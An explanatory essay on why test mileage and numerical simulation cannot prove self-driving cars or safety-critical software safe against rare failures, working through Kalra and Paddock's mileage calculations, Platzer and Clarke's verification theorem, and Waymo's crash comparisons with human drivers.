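# Why testing cannot guarantee safety against rare failures: test mileage for self-driving cars and Platzer and Clarke's limits on numerical verification

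## What would it mean to guarantee that a system is safe?

Engineers test a machine before they let people depend on it. They drive the car, fly the aircraft in a simulator, or run the software on thousands of inputs, and fix whatever goes wrong. This is enough for most products, but many researchers argue that testing alone can never guarantee the safety of systems whose rare failures kill people. Two results support much of their argument. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive before their record could show that they are safe. In 2007, the computer scientists André Platzer and Edmund Clarke proved a theorem in *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* that limits what a computer can learn about a moving system by calculating its behaviour at separate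 points.

The test-mileage calculation concerns a failure rate, meaning the expected number of failures per mile, hour or use, while Platzer and Clarke's theorem concerns the absence of any failure. People who cite both often confuse the two, so it helps to start with what "safe" could mean for a single car.

### Three claims about one car

A self-driving car might pass every test its makers give it, covering 10,000 miles of public road without a crash and stopping for every dummy pedestrian on the test track. Strictly, the makers can conclude only that this car, with this version of its software, did not crash on those miles. Any broader conclusion is an inference and may be weak. A car that crashes once per million miles on average would still finish 10,000 miles without a crash about 99 times in 100.

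How much more evidence the makers need depends on which of these they want to assert:

1. The failure rate is below a stated number, such as one crash per million miles. This is a rate claim.
2. The probability of failure is zero.
3. No permitted input or starting state leads to failure. This is a universal claim.

The list runs from weak to strong. If no permitted state leads to failure, then failure has probability zero, and if so, the failure rate is below any positive number. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose a program controls a car's brakes, and the car's speed when it needs to brake is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 30 metres per second. A fault makes the program ignore obstacles when the speed is between 20 and 20.00002 metres per second. That band is a millionth of the whole range, so one braking in a million fails. The claim "fewer than one failure in 100,000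 brakings" is then true, even though the probability of failure is not zero.

The fault could also occur at only one speed. If the program divides by the speed minus 20, it breaks down when the speed is exactly 20 metres per second. A speed drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being exactly 20, so the probability of failure is zero. Mathematicians say that the set of bad speeds has measure zero. The universal claim is still false, because 20 metres per second is a permitted speed and the car hits the obstacle from that speed.

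A failure that has probability zero on paper can still happen in practice, because real sensors round their readings. If the speedometer rounds to the nearest tenth of a metre per second, it will show 20.0 about once in every 200 brakings, and the failure will occur within days. Somebody who wants the car to crash could also choose that speed on purpose.

### What a test can settle

A road test samples the car's operating domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) describes the space of driving situations as too large for testing to ensure ultra-dependable operation. It adds that the rarest events often matter most to the decision to release a car, which leaves considerable doubt even after millions of miles. The sample also has to include the conditions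 being judged, so ten thousand dry miles in Arizona are poor evidence about how a car drives in snow.

A test run on a computer is a numerical evaluation of a model. The engineer writes down equations for the car's motion, chooses a starting speed and distance, and calculates where the car ends up. Platzer and Clarke contrast this with symbolic computation, which manipulates expressions such as x² + 2xy and gets results that hold for every x and y. A numerical algorithm works with specific values such as 1.421. In a limited time it can evaluate only finitely many points, and these give limited information about what happens between them.

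Such a test also gives the engineer evidence about the model, and only indirectly about the car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on a published set of rules for self-driving cars, distinguishes proof, which covers every situation in a model of the physics, from testing, which gives evidence that the model behaves as expected and helps find bugs in models that nobody has verified yet.

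Both kinds of test can disprove a universal claim but cannot prove it. One failure from one permitted state makes the claim false, however many other tests pass. Even a million passes leave open whether the system would fail from an untried state, and the claim covers those states too. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote of software in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent.

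Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is a little too strong. If a simple controller has no memory and only twelve possible inputs, an engineer can prove it correct by testing all twelve and finding no failures. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, which would take roughly 585 years to test at a billion per second. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as speed, nobody can even list every possible value.

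A failed test shows that a system is unsafe only if the test started from a permitted state and the failure was real. Platzer and Clarke point out that a coarse approximation of a system may reach a bad state that the system itself cannot reach, so the analyst has to refine the approximation before accepting such a failure as real.

Claims about rates are different. Suppose the claim is that a car crashes less than once in a million miles. A single crash does not refute it, because a car with a rate that low will still crash occasionally, and miles driven without a crash do support it. Evidence can accumulate for or against the claim, but the difficulty is how much is needed.

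### A braking car as a hybrid system

The 2007 theorem is about hybrid systems, mathematical models that combine continuous change with discrete switches. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a gas burner that heats two water tanks in turn. The temperatures change continuously, according to differential equations, while the burner switches between heating one tank, heating the other and being off. A car with its control software has the same structure, because its position and speed change continuously while the software switches between accelerating and braking.

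If the car starts braking at position 0 with a speed of 20 metres per second and slows by 5 metres per second every second, then after t seconds its speed is 20 − 5t and its position is 20t − 2.5t², until it stops. The car's position and speed together make up its state. A system's flow is the function that gives its state after a given time from a given starting state. In this example, the flow gives a position of 30 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second after two seconds, and a position of 40 metres and a speed of 0 after four. A car braking from speed v at a constant rate b has a stopping distance of v²/(2b).

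Suppose a wall stands ahead of a car. The universal claim is that the car never reaches the wall, from any permitted starting state and under any sequence of switches the software allows. Doyen and colleagues call a system safe when it can't reach any bad state. Computing which states a system can reach from a set of starting states is called image computation.

Switching between accelerating and braking makes safety harder to guarantee. Imagine software that decides once a second and may accelerate, by 2 metres per second every second, whenever the wall is further away than the car's current stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with the wall 60 metres away, the rule permits acceleration because the car needs only 40 metres to stop. One second later the car has moved 21 metres and is travelling at 22 metres per second. It now needs 48.4 metres to stop, but the wall is 39 metres away.

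Nathan Fulton and Platzer's 2018 paper on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software), *Safe AI for CPS*, gives the condition the rule should have used. The car may accelerate only if its distance to the wall exceeds the distance it will cover before its next decision plus the stopping distance from its new, higher speed. With these numbers, the distance to the wall must exceed 69.4 metres.

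Their model also allows for disturbances, such as brakes that slow the car less than they should. If a disturbance can reduce the braking by 1 metre per second per second, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 40 metres to 50. Fulton and Platzer reject planning for 40 metres even if the disturbance happens in only 5% of brakings, because it may still happen at some point in a long drive. If the brakings are independent, the probability of at least one such disturbance in a hundred brakings is 99.4%.

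Nobody would dispute the need to plan for a disturbance that has a 5% chance of happening. If the chance is one in a trillion, someone who wants a low failure rate would accept the risk, but someone who wants to guarantee safety in every case still has to plan for it. Fulton and Platzer allow for accepting the risk, since they recommend considering every possible outcome unless a probabilistic answer about safety is good enough.

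### The two results and the argument built on them

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and for some comparisons hundreds of billions, before the driving record could show statistically how safe they are. Their result applies to claims about how often the cars fail.

Platzer and Clarke proved that an algorithm that can only evaluate a system's flow at individual points cannot in general decide whether the system reaches an unsafe state, even during a single step of continuous motion. Their result concerns the claim that every state the system reaches is safe, and it no longer applies if the algorithm is also given a derivative bound, which is a known limit on how fast the flow can change.

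The mileage calculation soon appeared in research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) called testing alone "an intractable approach" to checking systems that operate in open environments, such as self-driving cars. Their *Safe AI for CPS* called it "completely infeasible" to establish the statistical safety of such cars by testing. A year later, their *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stated more firmly that "testing alone cannot guarantee safety".

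All three sentences cite only Kalra and Paddock. Platzer did not cite the 2007 theorem, although he had co-written it. The change of wording also matters, because the mileage calculation supports "intractable" and "infeasible", which mean that testing would take too much driving to be practical. It does not establish that a guarantee is impossible, as "cannot guarantee" suggests.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, again cited only the mileage study when they called a purely statistical approach to safety intractable. They thought it more important that, under this approach, even a slight modification of the system must trigger a complete recertification. They cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the death caused by an Uber test car in Arizona as examples of the danger of assuming that a system stays safe through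 small changes. If they are right, a company that updates its software every month cannot simply add together the test miles from different months.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) combines the two arguments in two sentences on related work. The paper describes a learning system that checks each action against a formally verified rule before carrying it out. Hunt and colleagues write that when a failure would be dangerous, it is usually not enough for a system to be safe on average or with high probability. The guarantee has to hold in every case, "even for rare and measure-zero events". They add that numerical testing falls short of this in practice, citing Kalra and Paddock, and in theory, citing Platzer and Clarke.

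The phrase about rare and measure-zero events fits both gaps in the braking example, the narrow band of speeds and the single speed. The citations fit less well. Kalra and Paddock did not calculate what it would take to show that a car *never* fails, but their result still helps, because a record too short to support a low failure rate is also too short to show that the car never fails. The theorem is about evaluating the flow of a mathematical model, not about driving a car on a public road.

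So the two results are better read as separate arguments for one conclusion than as the practical and theoretical halves of a single proof. Readers who only want to show that self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers can ignore the theorem and focus on the test mileage required. The mileage figure is of little use to anyone who wants a proof that no collision is possible, because no finite number of miles could provide one.

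The mileage study is still widely used, sometimes to support a stronger claim than its arithmetic allows. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kalra and Paddock found that the safety of self-driving cars on public roads is "impossible to demonstrate" by statistics. But they calculated how many miles such a demonstration would require, and whether anyone can drive that far depends on the size of the fleet, the kind of failure in question and the human failure rate used as the benchmark.

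## How many miles would show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver?

In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, and 32,719 people died on their roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this rate as their benchmark in *Driving to safety*. Google's 55 test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without killing anyone. Human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths on average over that distance, so the lack of deaths was almost no evidence of whether Google's cars were as safe as human drivers.

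Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles would be enough to support each of three claims. They began with the claim that needs the fewest miles, that the car's death rate is below the benchmark, and assumed that nobody dies during the test.

### A test in which nobody dies

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of killing someone in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. It gets through one mile without a death with probability R = 1 − F, and through n miles with probability Rⁿ. If Rⁿ is very small, a car with that death rate would hardly ever finish the test without a death, so a car that does finish it is probably better. Kalra and Paddock define the confidence level as C = 1 − Rⁿ and solve for the number of miles:

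n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or −2.996. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the bottom is −0.0000000109. Dividing the two gives 275 million miles.

When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and 2.996 is nearly 3, so n is about 3/F. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of less than one crash per million miles, a car has to drive 3 million miles without crashing. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the mileage needed to test the death rate to about 422 million. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, the 3 becomes 0.7 and the mileage falls to 64 million.

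*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what the 95% means. If the car's true death rate were above the benchmark, the car would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The benchmark is then an upper confidence bound on the car's death rate, calculated by a method that gives a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safer than a human driver. To calculate that probability, someone must first say how likely they thought it was before the test.

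Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of finishing 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 5% for a car exactly as deadly as human drivers and 74% for one ten times as safe. Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound because they expect self-driving cars to kill people occasionally.

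They give the general formula for a test with failures but no mileages for it. The mileages can be calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. If the expected number of deaths at the benchmark rate is m, the probability of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, and the probability of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). The second probability falls to 5% when m is 4.74, or about 435 million miles. With two deaths, m has to reach 6.30, or about 578 million miles. Compared with a test with no deaths, the first death adds 160 million miles, or seven years of driving for the fleet of 100.

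Testers also have to decide on the mileage before they start. Suppose they plan to stop at 275 million miles but extend the test to 435 million after one death. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers then has two chances to pass, which by the same arithmetic raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Measuring the death rate

A record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate, and estimating the rate itself requires some deaths to count. When events are rare and independent, a count of x typically differs from its long-run average by about √x. Kalra and Paddock use this to calculate a 95% confidence interval from x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. As a fraction of the count, the margin on each side is 1.96/√x.

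To know the rate to within 20%, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before reaching that number, which would take the 100 cars about 400 years. Knowing the rate to within 5% would take 1,537 deaths and 141 billion miles.

Measuring a safer car's death rate takes more miles. A car with half the human death rate has to drive twice as far, 17.6 billion miles, to produce the same 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that as self-driving cars improve, measuring their performance accurately becomes harder and perhaps impossible. They are right, but a regulator may not need such accuracy. If a car's death rate were a tenth of the human one, an estimate that was wrong by half would still show that the car was much safer than a human driver.

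### Showing that the car is better

The third calculation comes closest to the decision a regulator has to make. It assumes that the car is no safer than a human driver and works out how long a test would have to be to reject that assumption. Developers can reject it if the upper confidence bound on the car's death rate falls below the benchmark.

Suppose the car really is 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The gap between the deaths that human drivers would cause and the deaths that the car causes grows in proportion to the miles driven. The random variation in the car's count grows only with the square root of the miles. A long enough test will therefore make the gap stand out. If H is the benchmark rate and λ is the car's rate, the gap equals 1.645 times the typical variation when

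n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

The multiplier is 1.645 this time because only an error in one direction matters. The formula gives about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause 54 deaths over that distance and the car 43 on average, and a difference of 11 is just large enough to be statistically significant.

But 43 deaths is only the car's average. About half the time it will cause more and fail the test, even though it is safer than a human driver. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and 5 billion miles gives a power of only 50%. Kalra and Paddock want to avoid both passing a dangerous car, which puts people at risk, and failing a good one, which delays a technology that could save lives. To raise the power to 80%, they replace 1.645 in the formula with 1.645 + 0.842. This raises the requirement to 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the fleet.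 Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99.

The required mileage depends heavily on how much better the car is than a human driver. For a 5% improvement it is 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". For a 50% improvement the formula gives 1.1 billion miles.

For a 90% improvement over the human benchmark, the formula gives only 70 million miles. That is too low, because even a car that never kills anyone would need 275 million miles to show that it beats the benchmark. The formula uses an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected, and a car that safe would probably cause no deaths in 70 million miles. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 435 million miles, with at most one death allowed. This correction supports Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that 100 cars could not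 practically drive far enough to demonstrate any improvement between 5% and 90%.

Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which takes fewer miles because the developers only have to show that the car is worse than human drivers by no more than a small margin. If regulators tolerated a death rate up to 20% above the benchmark and the car's actual rate was 20% below it, the same formula would give 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The fleet of 100 would still need about 130 years to drive that far.

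### Injuries and crashes

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so estimating their rates takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock used benchmark rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The years in this table are for their fleet of 100 cars.

| Claim to support | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is at most the benchmark, with no failures in the test (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
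| Rate measured to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate is 20% better than the benchmark (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The crash figures in the first row assume a car that never crashes, but Google's fleet had 11 crashes in its 1.3 million miles. Seven were too minor to report to the authorities. At the rate in the human statistics, human drivers would have had about 2.5 crashes over the same distance. If Google's other four crashes are comparable with those, chance could easily explain the difference.

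Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. She was right about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 over that distance, but too pessimistic about crashes. Human drivers would have 19 reported crashes over the same distance. A Poisson calculation gives a test of a car that crashes half as often about a 75% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the car crashes less often than human drivers. Still, a low crash rate does not prove a low death rate, because a car could avoid most minor collisions but handle the worst emergencies badly.

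The years in the table are more out of date than the miles because they depend on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 1,000 cars would drive the same miles in a tenth of the time. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo reached 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026.

### What the calculation takes for granted

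Multiplying R by itself n times is correct only if a failure in one mile does not make a failure in another more likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt that this condition holds. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a run of mistakes. Software also often fails on a particular group of similar inputs, and a car that encounters one of them tends to encounter more.

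If failures come in bursts, a car with the same overall failure rate can go further without one. Suppose that after each failure there is a 50% chance that the next mile brings another. The average burst then contains two failures, and demonstrating the same overall failure rate takes about 550 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million. Assuming independence therefore tends to understate the miles required, though Salako and Zhao identify cases in which the assumption still leads to a cautious conclusion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence between successive decisions of a car's safety monitor as "only approximate, at best". For deaths, dependence between cars probably matters more than dependence between consecutive miles, because every car in a fleet may run the same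 faulty update or meet the same snowstorm.

The calculation is also valid only if the car stays the same throughout the test. Developers fix problems as they find them, so Kalra and Paddock warn that proving the changed car is safe may take still more miles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) take a stricter view in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, where they argue that even a small change to the software means starting the test again. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues share this view.

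Counting each software version's miles separately would leave companies with almost no usable miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counts three versions of Waymo's software in crash reports spanning less than a year. Adding the miles from all versions together can mislead, because old crashes make the car look worse than it is if updates have improved it, and old crash-free miles make it look better than it is if the latest update introduced a fault.

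Zhao and colleagues partly defend adding together miles driven with different versions of the software. A self-driving car may have a simple safety system, separate from the software that learns, which stops the car when something goes wrong. If this system prevents most failures, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, since new driving software also changes the failures that the safety system has to catch.

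The benchmark is also uncertain, mainly because it depends on which human death rate the car is compared with. Random error is only about half a percent for a count of 32,719 deaths. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock thought it might keep falling, which would have raised the required mileage. Instead, the rate rose. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives 1.34 for 2022, and at that rate the first calculation requires 224 million miles instead of 275 million.

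Police records also miss many injuries and crashes. Kalra and Paddock suggest that the true human crash rate may be 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. If a company reports every minor bump while human drivers do not, comparing its cars with the lower figure makes them look worse than they are. Underreporting matters much less for deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that a proper test should treat the human rate as uncertain, which would always take more miles.

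A larger error comes from where the cars drive. The national average death rate covers motorways, country roads, snow and drunk drivers at night. Kalra and Paddock say that test miles must match even the proportions of human driving, so if 10% of human miles are in snow, 10% of test miles should be too. Most companies have started in a much narrower range of conditions. If humans have half the national death rate on the streets where a company tests its cars, the company needs 550 million miles to show that its cars are as safe as humans there, not 275 million. On streets that are more dangerous than average, it needs fewer than 275 million.

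Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, thinks companies have an incentive to exploit this. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety specialists, Koopman (2025) called Kalra and Paddock's paper dated and listed problems that people have studied since. One is that companies can compare miles driven in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones. Another is that an average can hide a transfer of risk. For example, self-driving cars could kill fewer people overall but more pedestrians.

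The calculation treats each death as a separate event, although one crash can kill several people. If a fatal crash killed 1.1 people on average, there would be about 9% fewer fatal crashes than deaths, and the mileage required without a fatal crash would rise from 275 million to about 302 million. This correction is small compared with the effect of the choice of roads.

A related problem could make the benchmark of 1.09 too low instead. The national rate counts each death once but includes the miles of every vehicle. If a company's record includes every death in any crash that involves its cars, a fair comparison would count a death in a two-car collision between human drivers twice, once for each car.

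Some of these errors make the estimate of 275 million miles too high, but the ones that can double the required mileage, failures that come in bursts and testing on easy roads, mostly make it too low.

### What Kalra and Paddock concluded

Kalra and Paddock wrote that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", because they considered it impossible to drive enough miles to show how well the cars perform before consumers can use them. Once thousands of cars are carrying passengers, the miles accumulate quickly, but by then the public is taking part in the test.

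They recommended supplementing road tests with other methods, such as simulation, mathematical modelling, tests of particular scenarios and accelerated testing, which puts a product under more stress than normal use does. But they thought that even with these methods, it may be impossible to establish that self-driving cars are safe before the public uses them.

Two of their recommendations follow from this. The first is to run pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. The second is adaptive regulation, meaning rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. A regulator might require a pilot study, have a safety board review the results on a fixed schedule, and then tighten or relax the requirements. This seems the right response to their numbers, because if nobody can obtain the evidence before release, regulators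 can at least limit how many people are exposed while it comes in.

Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project at the time. The paper discloses this and states that neither the spouse nor Google influenced it.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, had reached a similar result for software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered systems, such as flight controls, that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours.

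One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. One failure is also too few for a reliable verdict. Butler and Finelli calculated that a test would have to continue until the third failure to have a 99% chance of rejecting software ten times worse than the target and only a 5% chance of rejecting good software. That would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

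At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause about one death in 3.7 million hours of driving, so the aircraft target is roughly 2,700 times stricter than the requirement for cars. A large fleet of cars can therefore reach the mileage in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, while no realistic number of aircraft computers could pass the equivalent test.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. One is for developers to fix each fault they find and use the improvement so far to predict how reliable the software will become. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% at the first fault to less than 0.1% at the sixth. Extending the trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

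The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority result. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers may make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see it happen.

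Slow systems can be tested faster. If a program receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 1.32 years. Engineers cannot speed up tests of flight control software this way because it receives ten or more inputs a second. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with it.

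### Telling a rare failure from none

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, wanted to replace mileage arguments with formal rules for driving. They argue for this partly with a short theorem about a car that has an accident with probability p in each independent sample, such as a mile or an hour of driving.

If a car has probability p of an accident in each mile, its probability of driving 1/p miles without one is (1 − p)^(1/p). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this is at least e⁻², or 13.5%, whenever p is below 0.1. When p is very small, it is close to 37%. A car that averages one accident per million miles will therefore finish a million miles without an accident more than a third of the time. When it does, its record is the same as that of a car that never has accidents, so any fixed procedure that uses only the record must give both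 cars the same rating.

They don't account for this in their own mileage figures. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, assume a speed of 30 miles per hour, and say that 30 million miles would be enough evidence that a self-driving car matches it. But 30 million miles is exactly 1/p, the amount their theorem shows to be unreliable. At 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 90 million. They also assume a human death rate about three times as high as Kalra and Paddock's, and correcting that too raises the requirement to 275 million. Their better-known figure of 30 billion miles, for a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, should likewise be at least 90 billion.

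Under the theorem, testing can still tell the two cars apart if the testers know which accident rate p they are looking for. After 3/p miles, the car that sometimes has accidents has a 5% chance of a clean record, and after 5/p miles less than 1%. But whatever mileage the testers choose, a car that averages one accident per ten times that distance will pass about 90% of the time. They can rule out any particular accident rate by driving far enough, but a clean record of any finite length is compatible with some rate above zero.

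## What has driving without a human at the wheel shown since 2016?

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports on its safety page that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. An earlier version of the page gave a total about 51 million miles lower for the end of March. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have taken more than 12 years to drive 271.3 million miles.

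That distance almost matches the first of their marks, the 275 million miles needed if nobody dies during the test. The exact mark depends on the death rate in human driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the mark to 272 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, which would raise the mark to 303 million, but one quarter is too short for a benchmark. Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week, so it will have passed 272 million in the first days of July.

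Passing that mark proves little, because at least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. With two deaths, the same calculation requires 572 million miles.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach the marks of 5 billion and 11 billion miles in about 23 and 52 years. If its yearly mileage doubled every year, it would reach them in 2030 and 2031. But both marks are for a car only 20% safer than a human driver. If Waymo's cars cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 1.1 billion miles, which would take about four more years at the current pace.

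Almost all the evidence about driverless crash rates comes from Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that other operators publish few mileage figures or none, and that no national rule requires them to. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. One competitor, Cruise, shut down its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another collision had thrown into its path. Waymo's record is therefore evidence only about Waymo's cars, and a company with a worse record has good reason not to publish its mileage.

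### Comparing Waymo's crashes with human crashes

Waymo's newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, took Waymo's crashes from the reports NHTSA requires of every company running self-driving cars. They calculated the human benchmark rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles, and they left out freeways because Waymo had driven so little on them.

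They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. A fair comparison with one company's cars requires this, and it makes a large difference because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

They also adjusted the human rate to match the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive, since busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. They raised the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of them to the police. They did not raise the rates for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off an airbag.

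Waymo now applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles, including those in Atlanta. The first three rows of this table follow from Waymo's published figures, and the last row compares the two known deaths with the national death rate. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference (95% interval) |
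|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% lower (79% to 85% lower) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% lower (77% to 85% lower) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% lower (85% to 99% lower) |
| Death | 2 | 3 | 33% lower (92% lower to 142% higher) |

The differences in injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries are statistically significant, but the difference in deaths is not. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone.

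The national death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Counting each death once per vehicle, at 1.8 vehicles per crash, would raise the human figure from 3 to about 5 and lower the mileage required with two deaths from 572 million to 318 million. Many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle, so the right mileage is probably between the two. Waymo had not reached even 318 million miles by the end of June.

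Waymo's lower injury rate compared with human drivers is hard to attribute to flaws in the data. The company would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold to erase the whole difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo's cars are often empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to hurt, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the rate of airbag crashes is lower by just as much.

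The reduction varies with the kind of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For pedestrian injury crashes, the figures were 93 and 7. The reduction in rear-end crashes was smaller, from 169 to 88, probably because a careful driver has less control over being hit from behind.

### An independent check

Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS, who do not work for Waymo, dealt with unreported crashes differently. They began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They excluded incidents that were not real crashes, that happened off public roads, or that happened while a human was driving the self-driving car. They read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the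 police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of those crashes, over about 50 million miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is between about 60% and 76%, based on a Poisson calculation. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

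The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, which may explain part of the gap, but the benchmark probably explains more of it. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo adjusts for the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven very little there by the end of 2024.

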